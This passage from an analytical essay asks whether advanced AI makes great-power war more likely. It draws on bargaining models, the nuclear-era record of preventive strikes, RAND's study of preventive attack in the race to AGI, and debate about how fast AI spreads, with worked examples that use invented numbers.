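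The result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that the uncertainty is symmetric in ratios, so that AI is as likely to multiply the risk by ten as to divide it by ten. If AI were instead equally likely to add or subtract 0.9 percentage points, the annual risk would be 1.9% or 0.1%, and the average would still be 1%. A forecaster can't choose between these two kinds of symmetry on the basis of ignorance alone.

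The average risk also depends on how likely each outcome is. If there is a 1 in 11 chance that AI raises the risk of war tenfold, and otherwise it lowers the risk tenfold, the average doesn't change. With a lower chance of a rise, AI makes war less likely on average. If AI has an 80% chance of leaving the risk unchanged and a 10% chance of each extreme, it multiplies the risk by 1.81 on average, compared with 5.05 when each extreme has a 50% chance.

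A tenfold change in the risk would at least be detectable sooner than a doubling. A decade of peace has a 35% chance if the annual risk is 10% and a 99% chance if it is 0.1%, so ten peaceful years would cut the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 26%. The expected annual risk would then be about 2.7%, still well above the original 1%.

### Could abundance lower the stakes?

Since the benefits of AI could be very large, Cotton-Barratt expects that some way of sharing them would leave every party better off than war. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, the declining state attacked because its chance of winning was about to drop by 0.4, while the two sides would lose a combined 0.2 of the stakes by fighting. If war would also make each side lose AI-driven growth worth 0.15 of the stakes, the combined loss would rise to 0.5, and the declining state would no longer gain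 by attacking.

This works only if the declining state expects to keep its share of the growth once its rival is stronger, which is also why Cotton-Barratt writes of sharing power as well as wealth. Many people and institutions value power for its own sake, and although two rivals can both become richer, they can't both gain power over each other.

AI could also make some resources less worth fighting for. Pruet and colleagues describe efforts to use AI to produce rare earths more efficiently and to find substitutes for them. They think this kind of resource independence can strengthen security but can also slowly destabilise alliances. They say Germany's invention of the Haber-Bosch process did so by reducing the need for natural saltpetre in explosives.

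### Better forecasting between great powers

If private information causes wars, better prediction should prevent some of them. The best evidence comes from an older technology, reconnaissance satellites. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) used data from 1950 to 2010 and found that states with these satellites were significantly less likely to get into high-casualty disputes with other states. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke explain that satellites make surprise attacks harder, which lowers most countries' chances of a successful invasion. States with spy satellites also tend to be rich and well armed, which makes it hard to isolate the satellites' effect.

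A three-part series of posts on AI prediction services and the risks of war, which begins with *A Framework of Prediction Technologies*, treats the satellite result as weak support for the idea that prediction brings peace. The series, produced in a ten-week project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, argues that better prediction tools probably would not leave great powers with fewer secrets. States that bluff to get better terms also have a reason to defeat each other's predictions. When satellites made the physical world more transparent, states could look for new kinds of secrecy, such as hacking. The series also draws on a formal model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, in which states that start with no private information choose to create some, for example by arming unpredictably.

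On this argument, the effect of better prediction depends on which states have it. If a great power gains much better predictions and a small one does not, there is less private information between them and war becomes less likely. Between two great powers, such as the United States and China, better prediction may hardly change the probability of war by this route. The argument is theoretical and uses no data on AI, but it weakens the case that better prediction would make great-power war less likely.

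Recent progress in AI doesn't settle whether it will make war more or less likely. Pruet and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. They also point out that a state that understands its rival better may become more confident of victory and more willing to attack. AI might help each side infer its rival's existing secrets from public information, while a new discovery made inside a small data centre could be almost impossible for outsiders to detect.

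According to the series, prediction should also help by favouring defence over the next 5 to 15 years, mainly through early warning, and by making agreements easier to monitor and renegotiate. But each government might trust only its own system, especially if nobody could explain how it reached its answers. *Possible worlds after prediction take off* finds no strong evidence that prediction would dramatically change how states deal with each other, but many plausible ways it could gradually make cooperation easier and war relatively less attractive.

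That final post also describes three possible worlds. If one government has by far the best predictions, the world is mostly peaceful under its rules. If good predictions are available to nearly everyone, trade grows and nationalism declines, perhaps after some turmoil in democracies. If several great powers hold the best systems, competition between them changes little. The third world looks most like the present. The first would be mostly peaceful once established, but the transition to it could still be dangerous, because that is when the risk of preventive war arises.

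### AI inspectors and binding promises

Verification could reduce secrecy if both sides consent. But information that proves compliance with a treaty can also give a rival a military advantage, as Vaynman explains in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Better monitoring therefore doesn't always make arms control easier. It also matters whether a technology lets a state control what it reveals.

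AI might help with this. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) describes a scheme for a buyer and a seller who don't trust each other with a secret. Each gives its private information to an AI agent inside secure hardware. The agents negotiate there and reveal only the agreed result. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that the hardware can make the agents delete what they learned. Applied to a treaty, such a system could examine a state's training records, report only whether the state had broken a limit, and delete everything else it learned. Both papers are about bargaining in general rather than treaties between armed rivals. A state could still withhold records, and its rival would have to trust the hardware.

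*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes AI-enabled verification as promising but under-explored, and dependent on favourable progress in both AI capability and safety. Any agreement needed soon would have to rely on simpler methods. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), traditional arms control uses physical measurements that experts can check independently, but no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens. The same limitation applies to AI systems used as inspectors.

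A treaty's prospects also depend on what it limits. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and AI is part of so many other technologies. Limits on developing superintelligence look more promising, since states could separate the largest training clusters from the computers that run military AI. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research needs relatively few chips, and that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

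Even perfect monitoring would not solve the commitment problem, because it would detect broken promises but not punish them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that agreements based only on verification could become unstable if states believed a rival might risk everything for a decisive advantage. Cotton-Barratt has a more ambitious idea, an AI arbiter that both sides understand and that has the power to enforce a treaty. It could provide the higher authority whose absence causes the problem, but he thinks the world is a long way from trusting one. National pride might also stop states from giving it real power over them. A less demanding alternative is for the leading state to promise restraint.

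### Danger first, remedies later

Timing may matter more than whether these tools eventually work. Cotton-Barratt expects the risk to rise before the tools are strong and trusted enough to help. Kempkey and colleagues think that communication and early-warning tools could offset or even reverse AI's harm to de-escalation if states deploy them in time. Cotton-Barratt's tentative priorities are AI-assisted arms inspections, automated negotiation and tools for democratic accountability. He also thinks that a lasting slowdown in AI would help, but that a temporary pause could make the following period more explosive, particularly if some states kept working in secret.

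If he is right about the order, the tenfold rise and the tenfold fall would both happen. Suppose the annual risk of war jumps from 1% to 10% for three years and then drops to 0.1%. The chance of war over the decade would be about 28%, compared with about 10% if the annual risk had stayed at 1%. The low rate would have to last for more than 30 years to make up for the three dangerous ones. If better tools shortened the dangerous period to one year, the chance over the decade would be about 11%.

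## The American nuclear monopoly and attacks on nuclear programmes

The arrival of the atomic bomb is a partial precedent for the dangerous years in Cotton-Barratt's argument. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and few people in Washington doubted that the Soviet Union would eventually build one. The United States stood to lose from this large shift in power and could still attack to prevent it. It did not attack the Soviet Union then, or China as it neared the bomb in 1964, and the Soviet Union did not attack China in 1969. But Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in 2025 Israel and the United States both bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

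### Washington and the Soviet bomb

American planners thought about preventive war from the start. According to Gentile, the idea of striking an enemy that seemed to threaten a strategic air attack became widespread after 1945, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, made the argument public. Time's *Background For War* (1950) reported that the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, wanted the country to consider "a war of aggression for peace". It also quoted an Air Force general, Orvil Anderson, who claimed he could destroy the Soviet Union's five atomic sites in a week. The Air Force suspended him. The main argument for war was that America's effective superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater.

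That superiority was less useful than it looked, because it did not ensure a quick or easy victory. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, set up a committee to judge what an atomic air offensive could achieve. According to Holloway, the committee reported in May 1949, when the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

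The Soviet test led to a review of American strategy, NSC-68, which Paul Nitze and a small State Department team wrote between February and April 1950. The Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior* has a chapter of the same name. Nitze thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn, but NSC-68 still rejected a preventive attack. It argued that such an attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun much of Europe and Asia, and that most Americans would find the attack repugnant.

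President Eisenhower returned to the question in 1953, after the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device. That September he asked his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the best moment. He also objected to a draft policy that ruled out aggressive action against Soviet territory. But the policy he approved that October did not aim to eliminate the Soviet threat, and by the end of 1954 his administration had rejected preventive war in writing. The new weapons made the coming shift in power more frightening, but they also made a war to prevent it more destructive, which seems to have been a large part of the reason for the rejection.

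Historians disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* that the impulse towards it was stronger than many scholars think. *Historical Trends on Preemption* maintains that the idea was never seriously considered, mostly because of a strong moral aversion to starting a war. Both could be partly right, since many officers and officials can favour an idea without a president ever considering it as a plan. For a forecast about AI, the reason for the restraint matters more than how close the country came to war. A moral aversion to striking first might hold however powerful AI becomes, but if the main obstacle was that nobody could see how to win with tolerable losses, AI that offered a way to do so would weaken the restraint.

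### Washington and the Chinese bomb

The records on China are fuller. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered doing about China's nuclear programme. China was much weaker than the Soviet Union and had no nuclear weapons, and it could not strike American territory in response to an American attack. Kennedy nevertheless expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the decade. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so much that it would be "intolerable".

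Kennedy wondered whether an unmarked aircraft could destroy the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple". Officials considered many other options, including sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs advised that overt force was unrealistic unless the Soviet Union cooperated or at least approved. They warned of retaliation and escalation, and added that even if the United States forced China to sign a test ban, it would have no guarantee that China would comply. In this case, the commitment problem was a reason not to use force.

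In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against China's nuclear programme, or at least Soviet acceptance of an American strike. Khrushchev replied that having the bomb would make China more restrained. That September Kennedy discussed commando raids with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down.

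Meanwhile, Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff was much less alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb. In October 1963 he concluded that it would not change the real balance of power in Asia, because American superiority would keep China cautious. In April 1964 he assessed four ways of attacking the programme and found that a strike would delay it by perhaps four or five years. China would then rebuild, probably underground and with better air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States might also fail to find all the targets.

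Burr and Richelson show that this last worry was well founded. China was enriching uranium for its first bomb at Lanzhou, but American analysts assumed the bomb would use plutonium and wrongly believed that Baotou had a plutonium reactor. They considered the Lanzhou plant incomplete even after it had begun producing material for the bomb. A raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou intact. In late August 1964, the CIA predicted that China would not test before the end of the year.

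On 15 September the senior advisers recommended letting the test go ahead rather than taking "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and President Lyndon Johnson agreed. They left open the option of attacking the facilities if fighting broke out for some other reason, and decided to approach Moscow again. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter to either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Johnson was also running for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam, which gave him further reasons not to attack.

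This episode doesn't show how much the drawbacks of attacking mattered on their own, because estimates of the bomb's importance fell while officials were still debating whether to attack. Robert Komer, a White House official, thought Robert Johnson's work had reduced the incentive for a strike. The later record supports Johnson's calmer view, since China did not turn on its neighbours once it had the bomb. But Kennedy held the more alarmed view for most of 1963, and even then he looked for a partner or a covert method instead of ordering an attack.

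### Moscow in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China's nuclear programme, which it had refused to help the United States stop. In August 1969, while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting along the border, Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear capability. Soviet leaders faced a hostile neighbour that disputed their border and might soon be able to hit their cities. They had thousands of nuclear weapons, while China had a few dozen at most. Some writers think President Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike.

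Burr and Richelson leave open whether the threat was a real plan, so the reasons for Soviet restraint are uncertain. China already had usable bombs, and if an attack had missed a few, China could have destroyed a Soviet city. Even a successful strike might have started a long war with a country of about 800 million people. The threat may also have partly worked without an attack, because the two governments opened border talks that autumn.

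### Attacks on weaker states

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor from the air in June 1981, before it began operating. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not strike back at Israel, but it later put more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert. Israel stayed silent about the raid for years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

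Iran had more sites and better means of hitting back. Israel began attacking its nuclear and military targets on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American bombers struck three nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. Inspectors could not verify afterwards what had happened to Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, so even after years of international inspections, the attackers did not know how far they had set the programme back.

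None of these strikes led to a war between great powers. Each attacker expected a nuclear-armed rival to be a grave danger, but Kennedy had expected the same and did not attack.

### Which programmes attract attacks

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Some of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on heavy-water production in German-occupied Norway, took place in wars already under way. They are better evidence of what states will bomb during a war than of what would make them start one.

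In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, another state's nuclear infrastructure, and tested statistically which conditions made this more likely. The three main predictors were an earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb, and sharply different foreign policy interests. The estimated coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95% range from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Another team got the same result from Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code, which rules out a slip in the calculation but doesn't test the choices behind the model.

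More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers, who accept serious consequences when the threat seems grave enough. This seems to contradict the deliberations of 1963–64, when both worries counted against a strike. But the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, few of which could inflict damage close to that of a great-power war. The prospect of retaliation might make little difference with these targets and still be decisive when the target could do far more damage.

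The predictors are also better at explaining why a government considers an attack than whether it carries one out. In 1963 China met all three conditions. The United States had fought it in Korea, Mao's government was highly autocratic, and the two countries were opposed on most questions in Asia. As predicted, Washington considered an attack at length, but it did not carry one out.

### When a hidden programme leads to war

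Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments choose to make. Models of preventive war often treat these shifts as happening on their own, like economic growth. Because the investment is a choice, a rival can deter it by threatening to attack. Whether the threat works depends on how much the weapon would change the balance of power relative to the losses from a preventive war, and on whether the rival can detect the programme.

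A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. (It leaves out bargaining between the two sides, which Debs and Monteiro include.) Suppose a state can build a weapon that would shift 0.4 of the stakes to it from a rival. Building it costs 0.05. The rival can stop the programme with a war that would do damage worth 0.1 to the rival and 0.2 to the builder. If the rival can see everything the state does, it will attack any programme, because 0.1 is less than 0.4. The state knows this and builds nothing, so there is peace. If the war would instead do damage worth 0.5 to the rival, the rival would not attack even a programme it could see, and the state could build its weapon.

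Now suppose that war costs the rival 0.1 again, but it has only a 50% chance of noticing a programme. If it never attacks without evidence, building is worth

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05

to the state on average, so the state builds. If the rival always attacks, the state gains nothing by building, but then the rival has no reason to attack. The only stable outcome is for both sides to behave unpredictably. The state builds 40% of the time. When the rival sees nothing, there is a 25% chance that a programme is hidden from it, so its expected loss from waiting is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, exactly the cost of war. It attacks half the time.

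The total chance of war is then 60%, and half of these wars are against a state that has built nothing. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons that turned out not to exist, was a war of this kind. If the chance of detection rises above about 58%, building is no longer worthwhile and the chance of war falls to zero. These percentages depend entirely on the invented numbers, but the example shows how better monitoring could prevent a war without changing the weapon's effect.

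*Peaceful Uncertainty* models uncertainty about future shifts in power, which states have to estimate from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems can still cause wars, but models that assume perfect foresight predict too many such wars. Uncertainty about how much a rival's programme will matter can therefore make war less likely, even though uncertainty about whether the rival has one can make it more likely.

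### What separated the cases

The table compares the six episodes on the two conditions that varied most among them. In all six, the potential attacker expected serious harm from the weapon.

| Potential attacker and target | How well it could see the programme | How the target could hit back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Badly, with no spy satellites | Invade Western Europe; later, use nuclear weapons | No attack |
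| United States and China, 1963–64 | In part, with serious errors | Attack Taiwan or American bases | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Uncertain | Fight a long land war; use surviving nuclear weapons | Threats only |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Well, with one main reactor | Very little, during a war with Iran | Reactor destroyed |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Well, once it had found the reactor | Rockets and missiles, which Syria did not use | Reactor destroyed |
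| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025 | Major sites known, uranium stock later uncertain | Missiles, but no nuclear weapons | Sites damaged |

Nuclear weapons were expected to be very disruptive, which was enough to prompt discussion of preventive war but not to start a war between great powers. A larger m alone therefore does not justify raising P(war | m). The forecast should also depend on whether a leader could expect an attack to succeed without unacceptable consequences.

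The cases can't show how much weight each condition should get, because the conditions occurred together. Fighting the strongest targets would also have done the most harm to the attacker, and two of those targets had the programmes that were hardest to observe. None of the cases involves a great power with a fully visible programme and no serious means of retaliation, which would show how much the expected magnitude matters when the likely harm from a war is not an obstacle.

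### How far the bomb resembles AI

A nuclear test is unmistakable. On the day of China's test, according to Burr and Richelson, eleven of the thirteen American stations able to detect its electromagnetic pulse did so, and debris collected by aircraft soon showed that the bomb had used uranium. The United States had misjudged the date and the fuel, but it knew immediately that China had the bomb. AI capability, by contrast, grows gradually, and governments may disagree about whether a particular system changes the balance of power. Without a clear threshold, a worried leader can always wait for better evidence. An intelligence explosion might bring back something like a deadline, but outsiders might notice it only after it had passed.

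Civilians also use AI widely. Kennedy could consider destroying a couple of isolated facilities, but an attack on large data centres would disrupt businesses and public services that have nothing to do with weapons. That makes an attack politically riskier and makes it harder to say which buildings belong to the "programme", although the largest training sites would be easy to find.

AI is hard to measure, which could raise or lower the risk of war. While AI's military value is in doubt, uncertainty about how much a rival's project would matter probably has the larger effect and makes war less likely. Once leaders agree that a particular capability would be decisive, uncertainty about who is about to get it could make war more likely.

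The bomb cases also mostly concern a leading state that was about to lose its advantage. With AI, people worry at least as much that a lagging state will attack before the leader gets too far ahead. The nearest parallel is the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when Stalin responded to the American monopoly by building his own bomb rather than attacking. This is weak evidence about AI, because the United States already had the weapon and the Soviet Union could expect to catch up. A state lagging in AI might expect its rival's lead to be permanent.

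There are too few episodes to quantify any of this. Even if the three great-power cases were independent trials with a 63% chance of attack each, a record of no attacks would not be very surprising, since it would happen about 5% of the time. The cases also weren't independent, because the same two superpowers faced the same kind of weapon within 25 years. The count of three is itself a matter of choice, because the years from 1945 to 1954 could count as one long decision or as a new one every year, and a reader who believes that Washington never seriously considered preventive war might not count them at all.

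## RAND's study of preventive attack in the race to AGI

The nuclear record can't show how much each condition for an attack matters. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) try to separate the conditions for AI. They suppose that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask how that would affect the risk of war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one.

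RAND's study assumes rapid AI progress, so its conclusion is already close to a conditional forecast. It concludes that war is unlikely even if AI keeps advancing quickly, and not merely because AGI may never arrive. But it describes the probability only as "low", which one reader could take to mean 1% and another 10%.

A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, is about preventive attacks rather than preventive wars. An attack, such as a cyberattack that ruins a rival's training run, need not start a war, so the chance of an attack could be several times the chance of a war.

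### The four variables

Jack Clark quotes the study's list of variables in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. They are the size, speed and durability of the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

**Size** is how much power the rival would gain. In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, Karl Mueller of RAND lists four things that enthusiasts have suggested AGI could supply: offensive weapons that no other state could resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and propaganda strong enough to reshape a rival's politics. A leader who expects the rival to gain irresistible weapons has more reason to attack than one who expects only faster growth, because growth has to pay for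 armed forces before it threatens anyone. RAND (2026) points out that the gain also depends on how much of AI's benefit remains after accidents, misuse and social disruption, so the country that adopts AI fastest may not gain the most.

**Speed** leaves less time for compensation, and less time for the declining state to catch up, find allies or steal the technology. But leaders also need time to notice the shift and prepare an attack, and a secret shift that took a few weeks might be over before anyone could respond. The temptation to attack is probably greatest when leaders can see the shift coming well in advance but expect it to happen abruptly.

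In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable, because most of the danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps worries about private information, which a long race prolongs, while Burdette and Demelash worry about the commitment problem, which a short race makes worse. They could all be right, in which case the safest pace would depend on which mechanism is stronger.

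**Durability** is how long the advantage would last. Suppose two states dispute something of equal value every year for 20 years, and the state without AGI loses half of that value in each year its rival is ahead. It would lose 5% of the total if the rival's lead lasted two years and 50% if the lead were permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that adversaries of the United States might expect to catch up in AI eventually or to gain some other strategic advantage. But if the leader could use a two-year lead to cripple the other state's programme for good, that lead would be as frightening as a permanent one.

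The other variables concern the attack rather than the technology. Its effectiveness depends on how many facilities the rival has, how quickly it could rebuild them, and whether force would work better than spying or racing harder. Its costs include the attack itself and any retaliation or escalation that follows.

A leader who thinks war is inevitable expects to suffer its harm sooner or later, possibly from a worse position, so that harm is a weaker reason to wait than it is for a leader who expects to live peacefully alongside a stronger rival. Burdette and Demelash's idea of inevitability also covers the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger, so fear of blackmail can have the same effect as fear of war.

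A rough calculation shows how the variables combine. (It leaves out bargaining, which the formal condition for preventive war includes.) Let L be the share of the stakes that a state would lose if its rival gained the advantage and used it, q the chance that the rival would use it, and e the fraction of that expected loss that an attack would prevent. If C is the expected cost of attacking, an attack is worthwhile when

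e × q × L > C.

Suppose L is 0.6, q is 0.5 and e is 0.4, so that an attack would save 0.12 of the stakes. The attack itself would lose the state 0.02 of the stakes, and it has a 20% chance of starting a general war that would destroy 0.9 of them. The expected loss is 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.2, which is more than the attack would save, so the state does not attack. It would attack if it were 90% sure that the rival would use its advantage, because the saving would then be about 0.22. It would also attack if the chance of a general war were only 10%, because the expected loss would fall to 0.11.

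If an attack would prevent only a tenth of the loss, even a leader who was certain of losing everything would save at most a tenth of what was at stake. So if the rival can easily rebuild, expecting an enormous shift in power isn't enough to make an attack worthwhile.

### Why war might stay unlikely

Burdette and Demelash describe when leaders might gamble on a preventive attack. The leaders would have to believe that AGI will shift the balance of power decisively and irrevocably, leaving them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force can prevent this without causing a general war that might destroy them anyway.

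Leaders are unlikely to hold any one of these beliefs, and even less likely to hold all four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of their holding the first belief is 30%, and that the chances of the second, third and fourth, each given the ones before it, are 30%, 20% and 30%. The chance that they hold all four is then about 0.5%. If very rapid progress in AI raised the chance of the first belief to 90%, the chance of all four would triple, but only to about 1.6%.

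But the beliefs may not be so independent, because frightened leaders may persuade themselves that their enemy is implacable and that a risky attack will work. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race might plausibly feel the same. If 90% of leaders accepted the first belief, and half of those who accepted each belief also accepted the next, 11% would hold all four. So the low estimate depends on leaders assessing the attack soberly even when they are very afraid of the alternative.

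Other analysts disagree sharply about the risk. Patell and Guest place work by Burdette and several co-authors at the low end of the range and proponents of deterring superintelligence by threatening sabotage at the high end. RAND has also published a less reassuring analysis, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which models the race as a game. If the two sides play only once, each sabotages the other. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that AI poses to both. Root's result is compatible with frequent attacks and a low chance of great-power war, because sabotage is not itself war.

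### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash base their findings on three scenarios of preventive action. To see why an attack to keep a monopoly might be the more likely kind, it helps to apply the variables to three simplified situations. (These are illustrations rather than RAND's own scenarios.)

A state that is behind and wants to stop its rival from reaching AGI has to act on a prediction, since nobody has yet seen what AGI can do. Its rival probably has the larger AI industry, with more sites to destroy and more people able to rebuild it. The trailing state also has alternatives to war. According to Mueller, China might let American companies do the expensive work and try to use the results better than the United States does, in which case it would want to spy on those companies rather than bomb them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control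 an AGI belonging to a private laboratory.

A state that already has AGI knows much more about what the technology can do, and therefore about what it would lose if a rival obtained it. Its AGI may help it find the rival's facilities and attack them, perhaps with cyberattacks instead of missiles. The rival's programme may be smaller, and a two-year delay may be enough if the leader's systems keep improving in the meantime. All of this makes an attack likely to be more effective or less damaging to the attacker.

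In a close race, both states have large programmes and either could plausibly win. An attack might decide who develops AGI first, but the victim could do similar damage in return, leaving the two roughly level again. A state that was clearly losing might welcome the destruction of both AI sectors, but two states that each expect to win have less to gain from such an exchange.

A good argument against RAND's ordering is that a state with a monopoly is already strong, and the more decisive its advantage, the less it needs a war. It could offer its rival a share of the benefits, or demand that the rival stop. Political leaders also tend to run greater risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, which would make a desperate state that is behind more dangerous than one comfortably ahead. But the state that is ahead may also regard the end of its monopoly as a loss.

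Whether each side feels threatened depends on how long it expects a lead to last. If both governments think a follower can catch up within two years, the laggard has little reason to attack because its weakness will be brief, but the leader can expect to lose its monopoly soon. If both think the lead is permanent, only the laggard has reason to feel threatened. RAND's ordering is therefore most plausible when the leader values its monopoly and expects to lose it unless it uses force.

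The nuclear record fits that ordering only loosely. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons when it bombed sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, although it has never confirmed this, and the United States had them when it joined the attack on Iran. The Allied raids in Norway took place before anyone had a bomb, but they were part of a world war. The race to build the first bomb ended in 1945, so no state since then could have attacked to stop a rival from winning it. The closest parallel to a monopoly on AGI is the American nuclear monopoly, which the United States did not go to war to preserve.

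The comparison also depends on whether it measures the risk once a state has a monopoly or the total risk from each kind of attack. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a preventive war before anyone has AGI. If that war doesn't happen, suppose there is a 30% chance that one state gets AGI well ahead of its rivals, and a 3% chance that it then goes to war to protect its monopoly. Once a monopoly exists, a war to protect it is three times as likely as the earlier war was, but it adds only 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.03, or about 0.9%, to the total risk, which is almost the same as the earlier war adds. A forecaster who thinks a monopoly unlikely could therefore accept RAND's ordering and still expect most of the danger to come before anyone has AGI.

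### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, describe a much less dramatic future in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed most of the economy but took decades to do it. They distinguish between inventing better methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and the way they worked, which took about 40 years. Organisations tend to adopt new technology even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because they need to know it is reliable. So a sudden improvement in the best AI system need not cause a sudden change in the economy or the armed forces.

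As Clark explains, Burdette and Demelash think slow diffusion would lower the risk of preventive attack, because states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up. Suppose AGI would eventually shift 0.4 of the stakes towards a state that has fully adopted it, and that the laggard starts adopting it five years after the leader. If each state needs 20 years to adopt AGI at a steady pace, the leader's advantage never exceeds 0.1. If adoption takes two years, the laggard spends three years facing the full shift of 0.4.

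Fearon and Mueller both expect that AGI, if it arrives, will take time to put to use. Mueller doesn't expect it before the 2030s, and assumes that major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to integrate it widely. Fearon notes that a new military idea requires engineering, production and training before it can be used. He suggests that the largest military benefit may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its defence industry far more efficient. He regards this as mainly a political and organisational problem, and the country that develops AGI first may not be the best at solving it.

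In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that impressive systems may not be very useful in practice, but much more capable tools have since replaced the ones tested. AI has also quickly become better at forecasting world events, but this doesn't show that governments rely on it.

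Military adoption is under way, but it is hard to measure. Patell and Guest cite American military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. That is a tiny share of a defence budget of more than $800 billion, although spending is a poor guide to how fast software spreads. War can speed up adoption. Fearon credits drones with helping Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine to hold back Russian advances. Neither country was a leading military power, which suggests that the benefits of a new technology can spread beyond the richest states.

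The size of the military shift once AI is in use is also uncertain. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that American forces look for uses of AI that rely on mass, deception, delegated command and resilience to cyberattack. If AI makes deception easier, a weaker state may find it easier to protect its forces, which would make the shift smaller. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) still distinguishes three views of AI's trajectory and advises policymakers to act under uncertainty.

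This evidence doesn't rule out a fast shift in one important area. A cyber unit could use a new hacking system within days, even though an army can't replace its vehicles that quickly. Slow shifts can also be dangerous. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because its leaders feared how much the Russian army would grow over the next few years. Slow diffusion therefore weakens the case for preventive war but doesn't remove it, especially when leaders already expect to fight.

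### What an attack might look like

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (geopolitical risks in a race to AGI) classifies the ways states might respond when a rival seems about to win the race, or when they have won it themselves and face challengers. In Mueller's general account of preventive action, a state might target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models or the people who work on them. It might use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, threats or disinformation.

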